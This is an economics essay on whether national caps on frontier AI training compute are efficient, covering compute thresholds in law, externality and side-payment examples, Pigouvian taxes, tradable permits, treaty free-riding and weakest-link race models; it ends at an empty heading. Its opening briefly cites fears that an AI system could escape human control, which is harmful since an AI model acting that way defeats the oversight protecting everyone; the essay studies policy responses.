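# Whether Separate National Caps on Frontier AI Compute Are Efficient

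## What a national compute cap is, and what would make a set of caps efficient

A national compute cap is a legal limit that one country sets on the computing power its developers may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The caps discussed here apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable existing ones. Advocates want caps because they fear that a capable enough system could do harm far outside the country that built it, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Each government could set its own cap. Economists have long studied, mostly for pollution and fisheries, whether limits chosen separately produce a good result for everyone. AI is a harder case for at least two reasons. Countries differ greatly in what they hope for and fear from it, and nobody has settled how the dangers from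 different developers combine.

### Training compute and why it is easier to regulate

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which learns by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers as it works through data. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP is a total count, whereas a chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, put the training of OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much.

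Developers pay for this growth because it has worked. As model size, data and compute rise together, the basic measures of performance improve smoothly, though performance on any particular task can jump or stall. Data and algorithms, the procedures that turn data into a working model, also contribute to these gains, so a regulator could in principle act on any of the three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares these inputs, along with human talent, on four properties. It rates compute high on all four and no other input high on any.

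Their reasons are mostly physical. A cluster of 20,000 top-end chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and satellites can usually see the building that houses it. While one user is running a chip, others can't use it, and its owner can cut off a customer. A published algorithm is harder to control because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Regulators can also count chips and check their specifications. Very few firms supply them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

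The ratings are the paper's own judgements, and it lists what could undermine them. Better algorithms get more capability from the same compute. Developers may learn to spread a training run over many scattered sites. Some narrow models could be dangerous at small scale. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its owner is running there.

### A ceiling on operations, a ceiling on hardware, and a reporting threshold

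The simplest compute cap forbids any training run above a given number of operations. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), an advocacy paper, proposes a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, with an exemption for a single international research institution. This is a strict limit, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. Miotti wants the ceiling to be global eventually but suggests that one major country start with a national one. He also proposes a lower threshold. Between that threshold and the ceiling, developers could train a model only if they first gave regulators evidence that it was safe.

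A government could instead cap the hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that exchange data at full speed with a fixed, pre-authorised group of other chips but only very slowly with anything outside it, so that nobody can link them into a giant cluster. They call such mechanisms highly speculative and warn that the limits could hamper workloads unrelated to frontier training.

A chip that sustains 10^15 operations per second performs roughly 10^20 in a day, so ten thousand such chips reach 10^26 in a hundred days. If the law limits a developer to a thousand linked chips, the same run takes a thousand days, or nearly three years. A hardware cap therefore slows a developer but does not stop a patient one from reaching the same total, while a cap on operations limits the total however long the developer waits. Neither cap restricts how widely a company runs a finished model, except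 where limits on linking chips interfere, and running models already took up most AI compute when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

A compute threshold, unlike a cap, is a level of training compute above which duties begin, such as notifying a regulator or publishing test results. A developer who accepts the duties may exceed the threshold by any amount. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, defend using compute thresholds as a first filter. They consider training compute a very imperfect proxy for risk, but one that a company can measure easily and forecast before training starts. They argue that the decision whether a model is acceptable should then rest mainly on what the model can do.

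A cap bases that decision on the proxy alone, which is a real objection to caps of any kind. The best reply draws on Belfield's observation that people often discover what a system can do only after training it, when a dangerous system would already exist and could be stolen. He offers this as an argument for thresholds, but it seems to me to apply to caps too, at least for irreversible harms.

The reporting threshold and the ceiling would also move in opposite directions over time. Belfield expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only the few largest systems. Miotti wants the ceiling revised because new techniques make models more powerful at a given level of compute, which implies that it would have to fall.

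### The thresholds now in law

Under the text of the European Union's AI Act in force since July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities". The model then counts as having systemic risk, and its provider must meet stricter requirements. The Commission can also classify a model below this threshold as having systemic risk based on its capabilities, and it must amend the threshold when better algorithms or chips make that necessary. In 2025 guidance, the Commission estimated that a training run at this scale costs tens of millions.

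American states chose a figure ten times higher. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers must publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model, but the law does not cover firms that only build on other companies' models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with these two states because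 it also enacted rules on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. Belfield's list of texts that tie scrutiny to compute also includes a US executive order, since revoked, and a draft AI law for China.

All the enacted thresholds trigger duties, and none forbids a training run because of its size. Under these rules, a company can train a model at 10^27 FLOP if it meets its obligations.

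No government appears to have had a binding cap on training compute in force by early December 2026. The closest thing was a pair of bills that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September. Under the House version, as described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, developers could not train or modify systems of 10^25 operations or more until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, and the department's head would adjust the threshold every year. That would be a true compute cap, though a temporary one. Neither bill passed, and Sanders planned to revive his in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

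Other American measures restrain developers by different means. The accord that several large AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 commits them to internal controls and outside audits, but it is voluntary and, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes, has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic would let a federal judge suspend a model only if there were an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. That power would apply to one model at a time, regardless of the compute used. Washington also restricts the hardware that reaches Chinese developers, and it tightened the licence rules again in November 2026, but these export controls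 do not limit American training runs.

### What "efficient" means

Suppose two neighbouring households, Ana's and Ben's, heat with wood. For each household, the first log of the evening is worth £12 in comfort, the second £8, the third £4 and the fourth £2, after which the room is warm enough. The smoke from each log does £3 of harm in each house, whoever burns it. The harm that Ana's log does in Ben's house is an externality, a cost of her decision that falls on somebody else.

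Ana keeps adding logs as long as the next one is worth more to her than the £3 of harm its smoke does in her own house, so she stops at three. Ben does the same. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better by changing only their own number of logs. But each log does £6 of harm to the street as a whole, and the third is worth only £4 to the person who burns it. The efficient outcome, which has the largest total benefits minus harms, is two logs each. Moving from three logs each to two is also a Pareto improvement, because it leaves at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

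Now suppose Ben has asthma, so each log costs him £5 and Ana only £1. The harm per log to the whole street is still £6, so two logs each is still efficient.

| Case | Logs burned (Ana, Ben) | Ana's net benefit | Ben's net benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal harm, separate choices | 3, 3 | £6 | £6 | £12 |
| Equal harm, efficient | 2, 2 | £8 | £8 | £16 |
| Unequal harm, separate choices | 4, 2 | £20 | −£10 | £10 |
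| Unequal harm, efficient | 2, 2 | £16 | £0 | £16 |

Ben already burns the efficient number when left to himself, so any improvement has to come from Ana, who would lose £4 by it. The joint limit is efficient but not a Pareto improvement, and she has no selfish reason to accept it. But Ben gains £10, so they both come out ahead if he pays her anything between £4 and £10. Between countries, such a payment might be money, technology or access to AI systems.

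A national compute cap limits a country's training compute. Caps are uncoordinated when each government sets its own cap for its own benefit, taking the others' caps as given. A set of caps is efficient when, in every country, the last unit of compute allowed brings a gain equal to the total harm it does across all countries. Governments that weigh only the harm at home will normally set their caps too high.

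Separate choices can still be efficient when the harm each party would do to itself is enough to deter it, which matters for a danger as large as the one that advocates of caps describe. If each log had done £13 of harm in each house, neither household would have lit any, and having no fires would also have been best for the street.

### How the risks of separate developers combine

In the street every log adds to the smoke. With AI the shared danger might follow any of four rules:

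- Additive risk rises with every developer's activity, so that each contribution counts.
- Weakest-link risk depends on the least careful developer alone.
- Frontier risk depends on the most capable system in existence, whoever built it.
- Winner-only risk depends on the safety choice of whichever developer finishes first.

The efficiency of separate caps and the benefit of a single country's cap both depend on which of these rules holds. Suppose the leader, the country whose developers are ahead, trains at 10^27 FLOP and the follower at 10^26, and make the crude assumption that danger is proportional to compute. If the follower caps itself at 10^25, additive risk falls by about 8 per cent and frontier risk does not change. If the leader comes down to 10^26, additive risk falls by about 82 per cent and frontier risk by 90. Under the weakest-link rule, compute is the wrong measure, because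 extra restraint by the more careful country changes nothing while the careless one carries on. Under the winner-only rule, the leader's cap could put the follower in first place, which helps or hurts depending on which country is more careful.

Legislators have already had to guess at the rule. The findings in California's act, as reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. Although this is the legislature's expectation rather than a measurement, it fits poorly with a pure frontier rule, under which only the most capable system matters.

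### Where countries' incentives differ

Ana and Ben differed only in how much the smoke hurt them, but countries differ in at least three ways, which need not be correlated.

Countries differ in what they stand to gain from AI. A country that is home to frontier developers gives up revenue and perhaps military advantage when it caps them, and critics of the bills in Congress warned that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitiveness. A country without such developers gives up and achieves almost nothing by setting a cap, but it still bears the danger. Sastry and colleagues mention an argument for sharing the benefits of AI because everybody in the world carries some of the risk.

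Fear of catastrophe also varies, even within one capital. Sanders called AI a national emergency the same year President Trump signed an order that ruled out mandatory licensing of new models before release. A country's choice of cap depends on how much its government fears catastrophe, and an election can change that.

The last difference is position in the race. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a limit in the United States, the leader, would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models whose outputs they could train on (distillation) and weaker algorithms to steal. A follower that caps its own compute does not slow the leader and gives up its chance to catch up.

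## Theory when every country's training adds to the shared risk

The logic of Ana's and Ben's street also gives a formula for compute caps. The formula assumes that risk is additive and that every unit of compute is equally dangerous wherever a developer uses it. A government that counts only the harm at home, as Ana and Ben did, then sets its cap too loose whenever some of the harm falls abroad.

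Let country i set a cap xᵢ, which its developers use in full, and let its payoff be

10xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − dᵢ(x₁ + x₂).

The first two terms are the country's gain from AI. The first unit of compute is worth nearly 10, each further unit is worth less, and after the tenth there is no more to gain. The last term is the harm, where dᵢ is the harm to country i from each unit, whichever country trains with it. Country 1 is worried and has d = 4, while country 2 is confident and has d = 1. Payoffs are measured relative to a world in which nobody trains.

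An extra unit of compute is worth 10 − xᵢ to the country that uses it, where xᵢ is the amount it already uses. The worried country counts 4 of harm to itself from each unit, so it sets its cap at 6, where 10 − xᵢ equals 4. The confident country counts only 1, so it sets its cap at 9. Neither choice depends on what the other country does, so these caps are the Nash equilibrium. But each unit does 5 of harm to the two countries combined, so the efficient cap for each is 5, where 10 − xᵢ equals 5.

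| Caps | Worried country | Confident country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: 6 and 9 | −18 | 34.5 | 16.5 |
| Efficient: 5 and 5 | −2.5 | 27.5 | 25 |

The confident country has to make most of the cut, from 9 to 5, and loses 7 by doing so, so it won't sign unless it is compensated. The worried country gains 15.5, so if it makes a side payment between 7 and 15.5, both are better off than under separate caps.

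As in the example of Ben's asthma, the efficient caps do not depend on who suffers the harm. A worried government has a selfish reason to cap its own developers more tightly than its neighbours cap theirs, but its worry does not make the tighter cap efficient.

Separate caps are inefficient even when the countries agree about the risk. If both had d = 2.5, each would choose 7.5 and get 9.375, but each would get 12.5 if both chose 5. These identical countries could agree to choose 5 without either paying the other. Unequal fear does make separate caps more wasteful, however. In this example, the loss from each country's choice is half the square of the harm it ignores. The identical countries lose a total of 6.25, while the worried and confident countries lose 8.5, of which 8 comes from the confident one ignoring a harm of 4. If all the harm fell on one country, the total loss would be 12.5.

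For simplicity, the example assumes that harm rises in a straight line with total compute, so a country has no reason to loosen its cap when the other tightens. If the harm to each country were instead half the square of total compute, each would allow itself half a unit more for every unit the other gave up, and this leakage would offset half of any one-sided cut.

### When equal caps are the wrong caps

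Equal caps are easy to negotiate and explain, but they are efficient only if a unit of compute is equally valuable and equally dangerous in both countries. Suppose total harm is 5 per unit of risk, and each unit of compute adds 0.5 units of risk in the careful country and 1.5 in the careless one, perhaps because the careless country's laboratories are easier to steal from. The best equal cap is still 5 each, worth 25 in total. Caps of 7.5 for the careful country and 2.5 for the careless one are worth 31.25. Total compute is 10 either way, but the unequal caps cut the risk from 10 units to 7.5.

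Separate caps do not come close to this. If the worried country is also the careful one, and the harm again splits four to one, the two governments choose caps of 8 and 8.5, for a total of about 13.

The gain would be larger if the careless country learned to train as safely as the careful one. The efficient caps would then rise to 7.5 each and the total to 56.25. A limit on FLOP gives a developer no credit for taking more care, which is an old objection to using compute as a proxy for risk. Here, the loss from this flaw is larger than the loss from setting the caps slightly wrong. The analysis also depends heavily on the additive rule. If the danger depended only on the least careful developer, extra restraint by the careful country would have no benefit.

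### The race adds a second reason for loose caps

So far, each country has gained only from its own AI, but in a race, part of its gain is its rival's loss. Suppose that each unit of compute also lets a country take 1 from its rival, in market share or military advantage. Separate caps then rise to 7 and 10, and the countries' combined net benefit falls from 16.5 to 10.5. The efficient caps stay at 5 and 5 because the transfers cancel.

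Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the effect of shared hazard from that of competition for a prize in a model of AI laboratories. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. The labs' hazards add up, a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan calculates the smallest reduction in hazard for which a lab would accept a month's delay. Three labs acting as one would accept a reduction of 0.25 per cent, which just compensates them for getting their rewards later. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard it adds, so it requires 0.75 per cent. When it also risks losing the prize, it requires about 8.3 per cent.

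In this model, the neglected harm matters much less than the contest, at least at the margin. But Gan chose the strength of the contest to make racing labs put half their compute into research, so the 8.3 reflects that target and is not a measurement. The contest also looks much less important if one removes the neglected harm first, because each force multiplies the other.

A single government could impose a common rule on the labs in the model. Rival states have no government above them, and there is no comparable estimate of how much they would pay to be first. If competition between them is similar in strength to that between the labs, a country might far exceed its efficient cap even if it bore most of the harm itself.

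Gan also finds that the contest would vanish if every lab published its capability findings immediately, since no lab could get ahead. Each lab's research would then advance everyone's frontier, raising the shared hazard and bringing forward everyone's arrival in the same proportion, so a lab deciding alone would weigh the hazard against earlier arrival as the whole industry would. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and full publication between rival governments seems even less likely.

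### Why reasonable governments may want very different caps

The numbers 4 and 1 are arbitrary. Two governments that agree on the danger can still want very different caps, so a gap like that doesn't necessarily mean one of them has misjudged it.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (a 2023 working paper, published in a journal in 2024), Jones asks how long a society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. He compares the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10, with the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, which he puts at about 6 for an average American today. While that value is below 10, another year of growth is worth the risk. Growth makes people richer and their lives more valuable, so society should stop running the AI when the value reaches 10.

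How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, they should run it for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a coefficient of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, having become 57 per cent richer at a 4 per cent risk. Both cases assume the same growth and yearly risk from the AI. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5 and, at either coefficient, the average American should never switch the AI on.

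Jones points out that people in poor countries would be more willing to gamble for higher living standards. With the coefficient of 2 and the 2 per cent risk, Americans would refuse to run the AI. In a country with half the American level of consumption, however, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption. By Jones's formula, that country should run the AI for about five years and accept roughly a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a risk that Americans would also bear.

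Expected medical gains can change the acceptable risk more than expected economic gains. In a second version of the model, the whole risk comes at once, when people adopt the AI. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent in return for fast growth. If the AI also halves the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 29 per cent. Two governments could therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same safety report if one expects cures and the other expects only growth.

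Jones calls his yearly risk figures "completely made up", and he leaves out the option of waiting while safety research catches up. He also assumes that a single planner decides for everybody. Population drops out of his formula because the people who bear the risk also get the growth. It no longer drops out if the AI enriches one country with a tenth of the world's people but endangers everyone. If the other countries are equally rich, the total harm is ten times what the country counts, and the ratio of 10 drops to 1 when the whole world's lives are included. Running the AI for four and a half years, which suits the country, is then far too long for the world. At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, however, a rich country refuses to run it for its own sake, so no treaty is needed to stop it.

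### Taxing the harm

A Pigouvian tax charges a developer for harm that it would otherwise ignore. In the worked example, a charge of 5 per unit of compute would lead developers in both countries to stop at 5 units, and whoever set the charge would not need to know what compute was worth to the developers. If the countries differ in how dangerous their training is, the charge should be based on risk, which makes it 2.5 per unit of compute in the careful country and 7.5 in the careless one. The careless country could then lower its bill by taking more care, which it can't do under a cap.

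Setting the tax requires an estimate of the harm, which is mostly judgement for a catastrophe that has never happened. Someone must also set it for both countries, because the two governments acting separately would charge 4 and 1, which would have exactly the same effect as separate caps. If each government keeps the revenue from its own developers, the confident country still loses 7 by joining.

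Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a scheme meant to work without a world government. A voluntary body would arrange deals in which AI labs share compute, data and technical discoveries. It would charge a fee on each deal equal to the expected damage from speeding up both labs, and would spend the money on alignment research, which aims to keep AI systems to their intended goals. Labs would pay as long as the fee was less of a burden than arranging the deal themselves. The scheme also requires that the research not make models more capable, a condition Kapelko treats as a serious difficulty.

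However, the fee applies to cooperation between labs, not to training. A lab that makes no deals pays nothing, and a government programme that had all the chips it wanted would pay nothing either.

### Tradable caps

Governments could agree on a total, divide it into permits and let countries trade them. In the worked example the efficient total is 10. At that total, a permit is worth 5 to whoever uses it, and trade will leave each country using five permits, whatever their initial shares. Those shares determine who pays whom. If the confident country starts with 6.4 permits, it sells 1.4 of them for 7 and exactly recovers its loss. If it starts with more than 6.4 but fewer than 8.1, both countries gain. Permit sales compensate the seller as a side payment would, without anyone having to call them one, which may be the permits' main political attraction.

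They do this only if somebody has fixed the total. Helm (2003), in *International emissions trading with endogenous allowance choices*, studied what happens when each country chooses how many pollution permits to issue to itself and then trades them. Countries more worried about pollution usually issue fewer permits than they would without trade, but less worried ones may issue more because they can sell them, so total pollution may not fall.

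The same thing happens in the worked example if each government foresees how its own issue will move the price. The worried country then issues 4.5 permits instead of 6, and the confident one 10.5 instead of 9, so the total is still 15. Both countries end up using 7.5, at a price of 2.5, and the sum of their payoffs rises from 16.5 to 18.75 because the compute goes where it is worth most. But the worried country now pays for permits that its rival issued. Its payoff falls from −18 to about −20.6, and it would do better to refuse to trade. Helm notes that countries may fail to agree on trading when all of them must approve it. Godal and Holtsmark (2010), in *International emissions trading with endogenous taxes*, reached a more pessimistic result for climate policy. They found that a permit market may flourish among countries that choose their own quotas, but that it mainly redistributes income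 and leaves emissions reductions where separate choices would have left them.

### Can a permit market for companies carry over to states?

In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) work out a permit scheme for AI companies in some detail. It is meant to save energy and help smaller firms compete. Each year a governing body gives companies free allowances of electrical power, which they may trade or save, and they pay heavy penalties for exceeding them. The allowances cover only inference, the running of finished models. Bornstein and Bedi reject a general cap on the compute used for development as harsh and unrealistic.

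In their model, a company weighs the performance it gains from more FLOP, which shrinks with each additional operation, against a running cost a for each operation. When companies can trade allowances, each operation also uses up an allowance that could have been sold at price b, so companies perform fewer operations. If performance loss is inversely proportional to compute and b equals a, they perform about 29 per cent fewer.

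The formula for the company's choice does not include the number of allowances it received, so a company with more of them sells more. The whole reduction comes from the price, which Bornstein and Bedi assume rather than derive from the size of the cap, so the theorem applies equally to a tax of b. If a body handed out too many allowances, the price would in practice fall towards zero, and so would the reduction. Bornstein and Bedi also share out allowances generously. Each company receives them in proportion to the operations it already performs, so a company of standard efficiency normally gets enough to carry on as before.

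This scheme falls short as a limit on states in two ways. The model has no term for harm, so it can't be used to work out how many permits there should be, which is what countries disagree about. It also assumes a governing body that can penalise anyone who exceeds the limit, as governments can do to companies but nobody can reliably do to governments. The worry about leakage still applies. Bornstein and Bedi give the allowances away because they expect companies to move abroad if they have to buy them, and a country that capped its developers when others did not would run the same risk.

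*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a different proposal, the "Plan A" of Larsen and colleagues, which puts the steps in a workable order. Countries first agree to cap their total production of computing hardware and robots. Companies then bid for permits and trade them freely, and the state pays the proceeds out to citizens. The market allocates the compute, but the plan leaves the hard part, agreeing on the total, to diplomacy.

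### Paying the reluctant country

Side payments look affordable if the danger is nearly as large as advocates of caps believe. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations are given no weight. Jones has research and safety measures in mind, but a worried country could in principle use the same money to pay a neighbour to limit its training.

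The recipient may not need money, though. If the confident country is also the leader in AI, it is probably rich, and it fears losing its lead. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals that would instead have signatories share the benefits of AI and pool money and talent in a joint research institute. That would suit a follower better than a leader, which would be giving up its advantage as well as slowing down.

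Paying countries to lower their caps also encourages threats. A country that expects compensation for lowering its cap from 9 to 5 has an incentive to announce 10 before the talks begin. The payer needs evidence of what the other country would have done anyway and a way to check the cap afterwards, or it will pay for restraint that would have happened without payment or that never happens. Even an honest bargain has drawbacks, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists long negotiations, lost sovereignty and fewer chances to learn from different rules. In the worked example, these drawbacks would have to total less than 8.5 for the agreement to be worthwhile.

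### Free-riding on treaties

Even if the danger is large enough and the countries similar enough that no country needs paying, a treaty still has to survive each member's wish to leave. No court can force a sovereign state to keep its word. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) studies treaties that have to hold together on self-interest alone and finds that they can do little when many countries share the resource.

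The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a version of his argument with ten identical countries. Each unit of pollution that a country removes benefits all ten, and each additional unit costs more to remove. Treaty members choose what is best for them as a group, while every other country acts alone. The treaty is stable if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

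Without a treaty, each country's net benefit is 3,800. If two sign, they get 4,000 each, while the eight outsiders get 4,600 without doing anything extra. A third country can join at no loss. A fourth would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out. The total for all ten is 38,000 with no treaty, 57,200 with the three-member treaty and 200,000 with full cooperation. The stable treaty captures about 12 per cent of the possible gain. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, a 2026 review of this literature, still attributes the literature's grim result to free-riding.

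The worked example has the same mathematical form as the pollution-control model, with restraint on training compute in place of pollution control. With ten identical countries and d = 0.5, each country acting alone sets its cap at 9.5, while the efficient cap is 5. A stable treaty has three members, each of which lowers its cap to 8.5. This reduces total compute from 95 to 92, while the efficient total is 50.

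With other assumptions about costs and benefits, the number of signatories in the FAO's account ranges from none to all, but many countries sign only when cooperation would achieve little more than separate choices. A treaty could be easier to start among countries that differ, since some gain more from it than others, though the analysis then often has several possible outcomes.

In the same model, both countries sign when only two share the problem. This is the most hopeful result here for AI, because very few countries have developers at the frontier. Identical countries would need only the treaty, while the worried and the confident country would also need the payment, which would have to stop if either side broke its cap.

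In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) argues that a treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance. Trade restrictions on countries outside the treaty could do this, but he doubts that strong ones would be credible or legitimate. A country that stopped trading with a major economy would also hurt itself, which makes the threat less credible.

A treaty between two frontier countries would still leave out the harm to other countries. Suppose a third country trains nothing and suffers 2 from each unit of compute. The total harm per unit is now 7, so the efficient caps are 3 each, and the two signatories' caps of 5 are too loose. The third country has no compute to give up, so it can only offer money or something else the other two want. With a hundred such countries, each would benefit from the others' payments and could free-ride on them. The FAO found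 the same problem in paying tropical countries to preserve their forests.

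## Theory when the least careful developer sets the shared risk

Under the weakest-link rule, only the least careful developer's choices affect the danger. Hirshleifer (1983) analyzed such cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, something everyone enjoys whoever pays for it, is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer pointed out that it may instead equal the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, or the largest, as when many people try for one result that benefits them all. He called these the weakest-link and best-shot rules.

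Hirshleifer found that separate choices fall short of the efficient amount least under the weakest-link rule, more under the ordinary sum, and most under best-shot. When contributions add up, a person can do less and rely on the others. Nobody can do that under the weakest-link rule, because the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone. Hirshleifer thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty. Experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, supported his ranking of the three rules.

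### The less worried country sets the cap

The worried and the confident country keep the same gains from compute, but the harm to each is now dᵢ times the larger of the two caps instead of dᵢ times their sum. The country with the looser cap is the less careful one and also has the more capable system, so weakest-link risk and frontier risk are the same in this example. They would differ if a careless developer trained a small model.

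A country whose cap is below its neighbour's can loosen it and get more AI with no extra danger, so it loosens until the two caps are equal. Loosening beyond the neighbour's cap does add danger. The worried country would not go first past 6 and the confident one would not go first past 9, so the worried country follows the confident one to 9. Every common cap from 9 to 10 is a Nash equilibrium. The efficient common cap x is 7.5, where the two countries' combined benefit from the last unit allowed to each, 2 × (10 − x), equals their combined harm of 5.

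| Common cap | Worried country | Confident country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (worst equilibrium) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| 9 (best equilibrium) | 13.5 | 40.5 | 54 |
| 7.5 (efficient) | 16.875 | 39.375 | 56.25 |

If the worried country caps itself at 6 while its neighbour stays at 9, it gives up 7.5 of its gains and is no safer, whereas under additive risk the same cap was in its own interest. If the confident country comes down to 7.5, the worried country has no wish to stay above that level and comes down too. Total compute therefore falls by twice the confident country's own cut, which is the reverse of leakage. The confident country loses 1.125, compared with 7 in the additive example, and the worried one gains 3.375, so a small side payment is enough to secure the cut.

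Talks also help more here. Two governments might drift to 10, each because the other had. They could agree on 9 instead and both be better off, and neither would have a reason to cheat as long as it believed the other was complying. That agreement recovers 4 of the 6.25 that the countries lose at the worst equilibrium. Only moving from 9 to 7.5 needs payment or enforcement.

If both countries had d = 2.5, the equilibria would run from 7.5 to 10, and the best of them would be efficient. Identical countries would therefore lose nothing if they coordinated, whereas they lost 6.25 under the additive rule. The loss of 2.25 at the best equilibrium in the unequal case comes entirely from the difference between the two governments. In a correction to his paper, Hirshleifer (1985) drew the same picture for any two parties, with the equilibrium at the limit of what the less willing one would contribute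 and the efficient point beyond it.

When there are more countries, the best separate cap is 10 minus the smallest d, and the efficient cap is 10 minus the average d. With nine worried countries and one confident one, the efficient cap is 6.3 and the best separate cap is 9, which loses about 36 of a possible 198. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* reaches the equivalent result for computer systems that depend on the effort of many programmers. If all of them value the system equally, the programmer with the highest cost of effort sets its reliability, while the efficient level depends on the average cost. A larger group is likely to include someone with a higher cost, so reliability falls as the group grows.

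Varian also found that making whoever is responsible pay the others' losses does not, in general, produce efficient effort under the weakest-link rule. A standard of due care does, if anyone who falls short of it has to pay the others when the system fails. In the two-country example, a penalty of just over 1.125 for exceeding a cap of 7.5 would keep the confident country at that cap. But Varian had courts in mind, and after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue, so countries would have to impose the penalty when a country broke the cap, before any harm occurred.

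All this assumes that each government knows what the other gains and fears. In *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, Barbieri and Malueg studied the weakest-link rule when each participant knows only its own costs. Even if the participants are alike before they learn their costs, the best equilibrium is inefficient. Governments rarely know how much a rival would sacrifice for safety, so the reassuring result for identical countries is probably too optimistic.

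### Adding a prize for the winner

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, keeps the weakest-link rule but makes the players compete for a prize. Each of N players chooses how loosely to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, so a single number, xᵢ, stands for both. At some unknown level the technology becomes catastrophic, and that level is the same for everyone. F(x) is the probability that it lies no higher than x. Player i's expected payoff is

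[1 − F(x_max)] × πᵢ × xᵢ^α ÷ (x₁^α + … + x_N^α) − F(x_max),

where x_max is the loosest choice that anyone makes. A catastrophe costs each player 1, surviving without the prize is worth 0, and winning is worth πᵢ. The fraction made up of the x terms is player i's chance of winning. The exponent α describes how sharply the contest rewards strength. At α = 3, a player who is twice as strong as its only rival is eight times as likely to win.

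Polborn proves that in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, they all choose the same level, even if they value the prize very differently. A player below the loosest choice can improve its chances by loosening up to that level without adding to the danger. Only the player who values the prize most then matters, because if that player doesn't want to exceed the common level, nobody who values the prize less does either.

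It is always an equilibrium for every player to be as reckless as possible, because a player who holds back alone lowers its chance of winning without reducing the shared danger. Polborn, following Hirshleifer, assumes that players will coordinate on the safest equilibrium, but rival states may fail to do so.

For a level below the maximum to last, the most eager player must not gain from a small step beyond it. This requires

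α(N − 1)π ÷ [N(N + π)] ≤ the survival elasticity,

where π is the largest prize and the survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when x rises by 1 per cent. Suppose that the danger is proportional to x, and that two rivals each value the prize at a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost them. With α = 3, the best equilibrium carries a 6.7 per cent chance of catastrophe. With α = 30, it carries a 42 per cent chance. Players who fear catastrophe far more than they want to win can therefore end up close to a coin toss, if a small lead is likely to decide the contest. Nobody has measured α for AI, so the model shows what matters and can't give a forecast.

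A cap on compute fits a variant that Polborn discusses more briefly, in which x is costly, like an investment. Players who value the prize about equally still choose the same level, and the most eager one still decides whether that level lasts. But a player who values the prize much less may now stay behind instead of matching the others, and if x is costly enough, a decisive contest no longer always produces total recklessness.

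### Do more rivals make the race safer?

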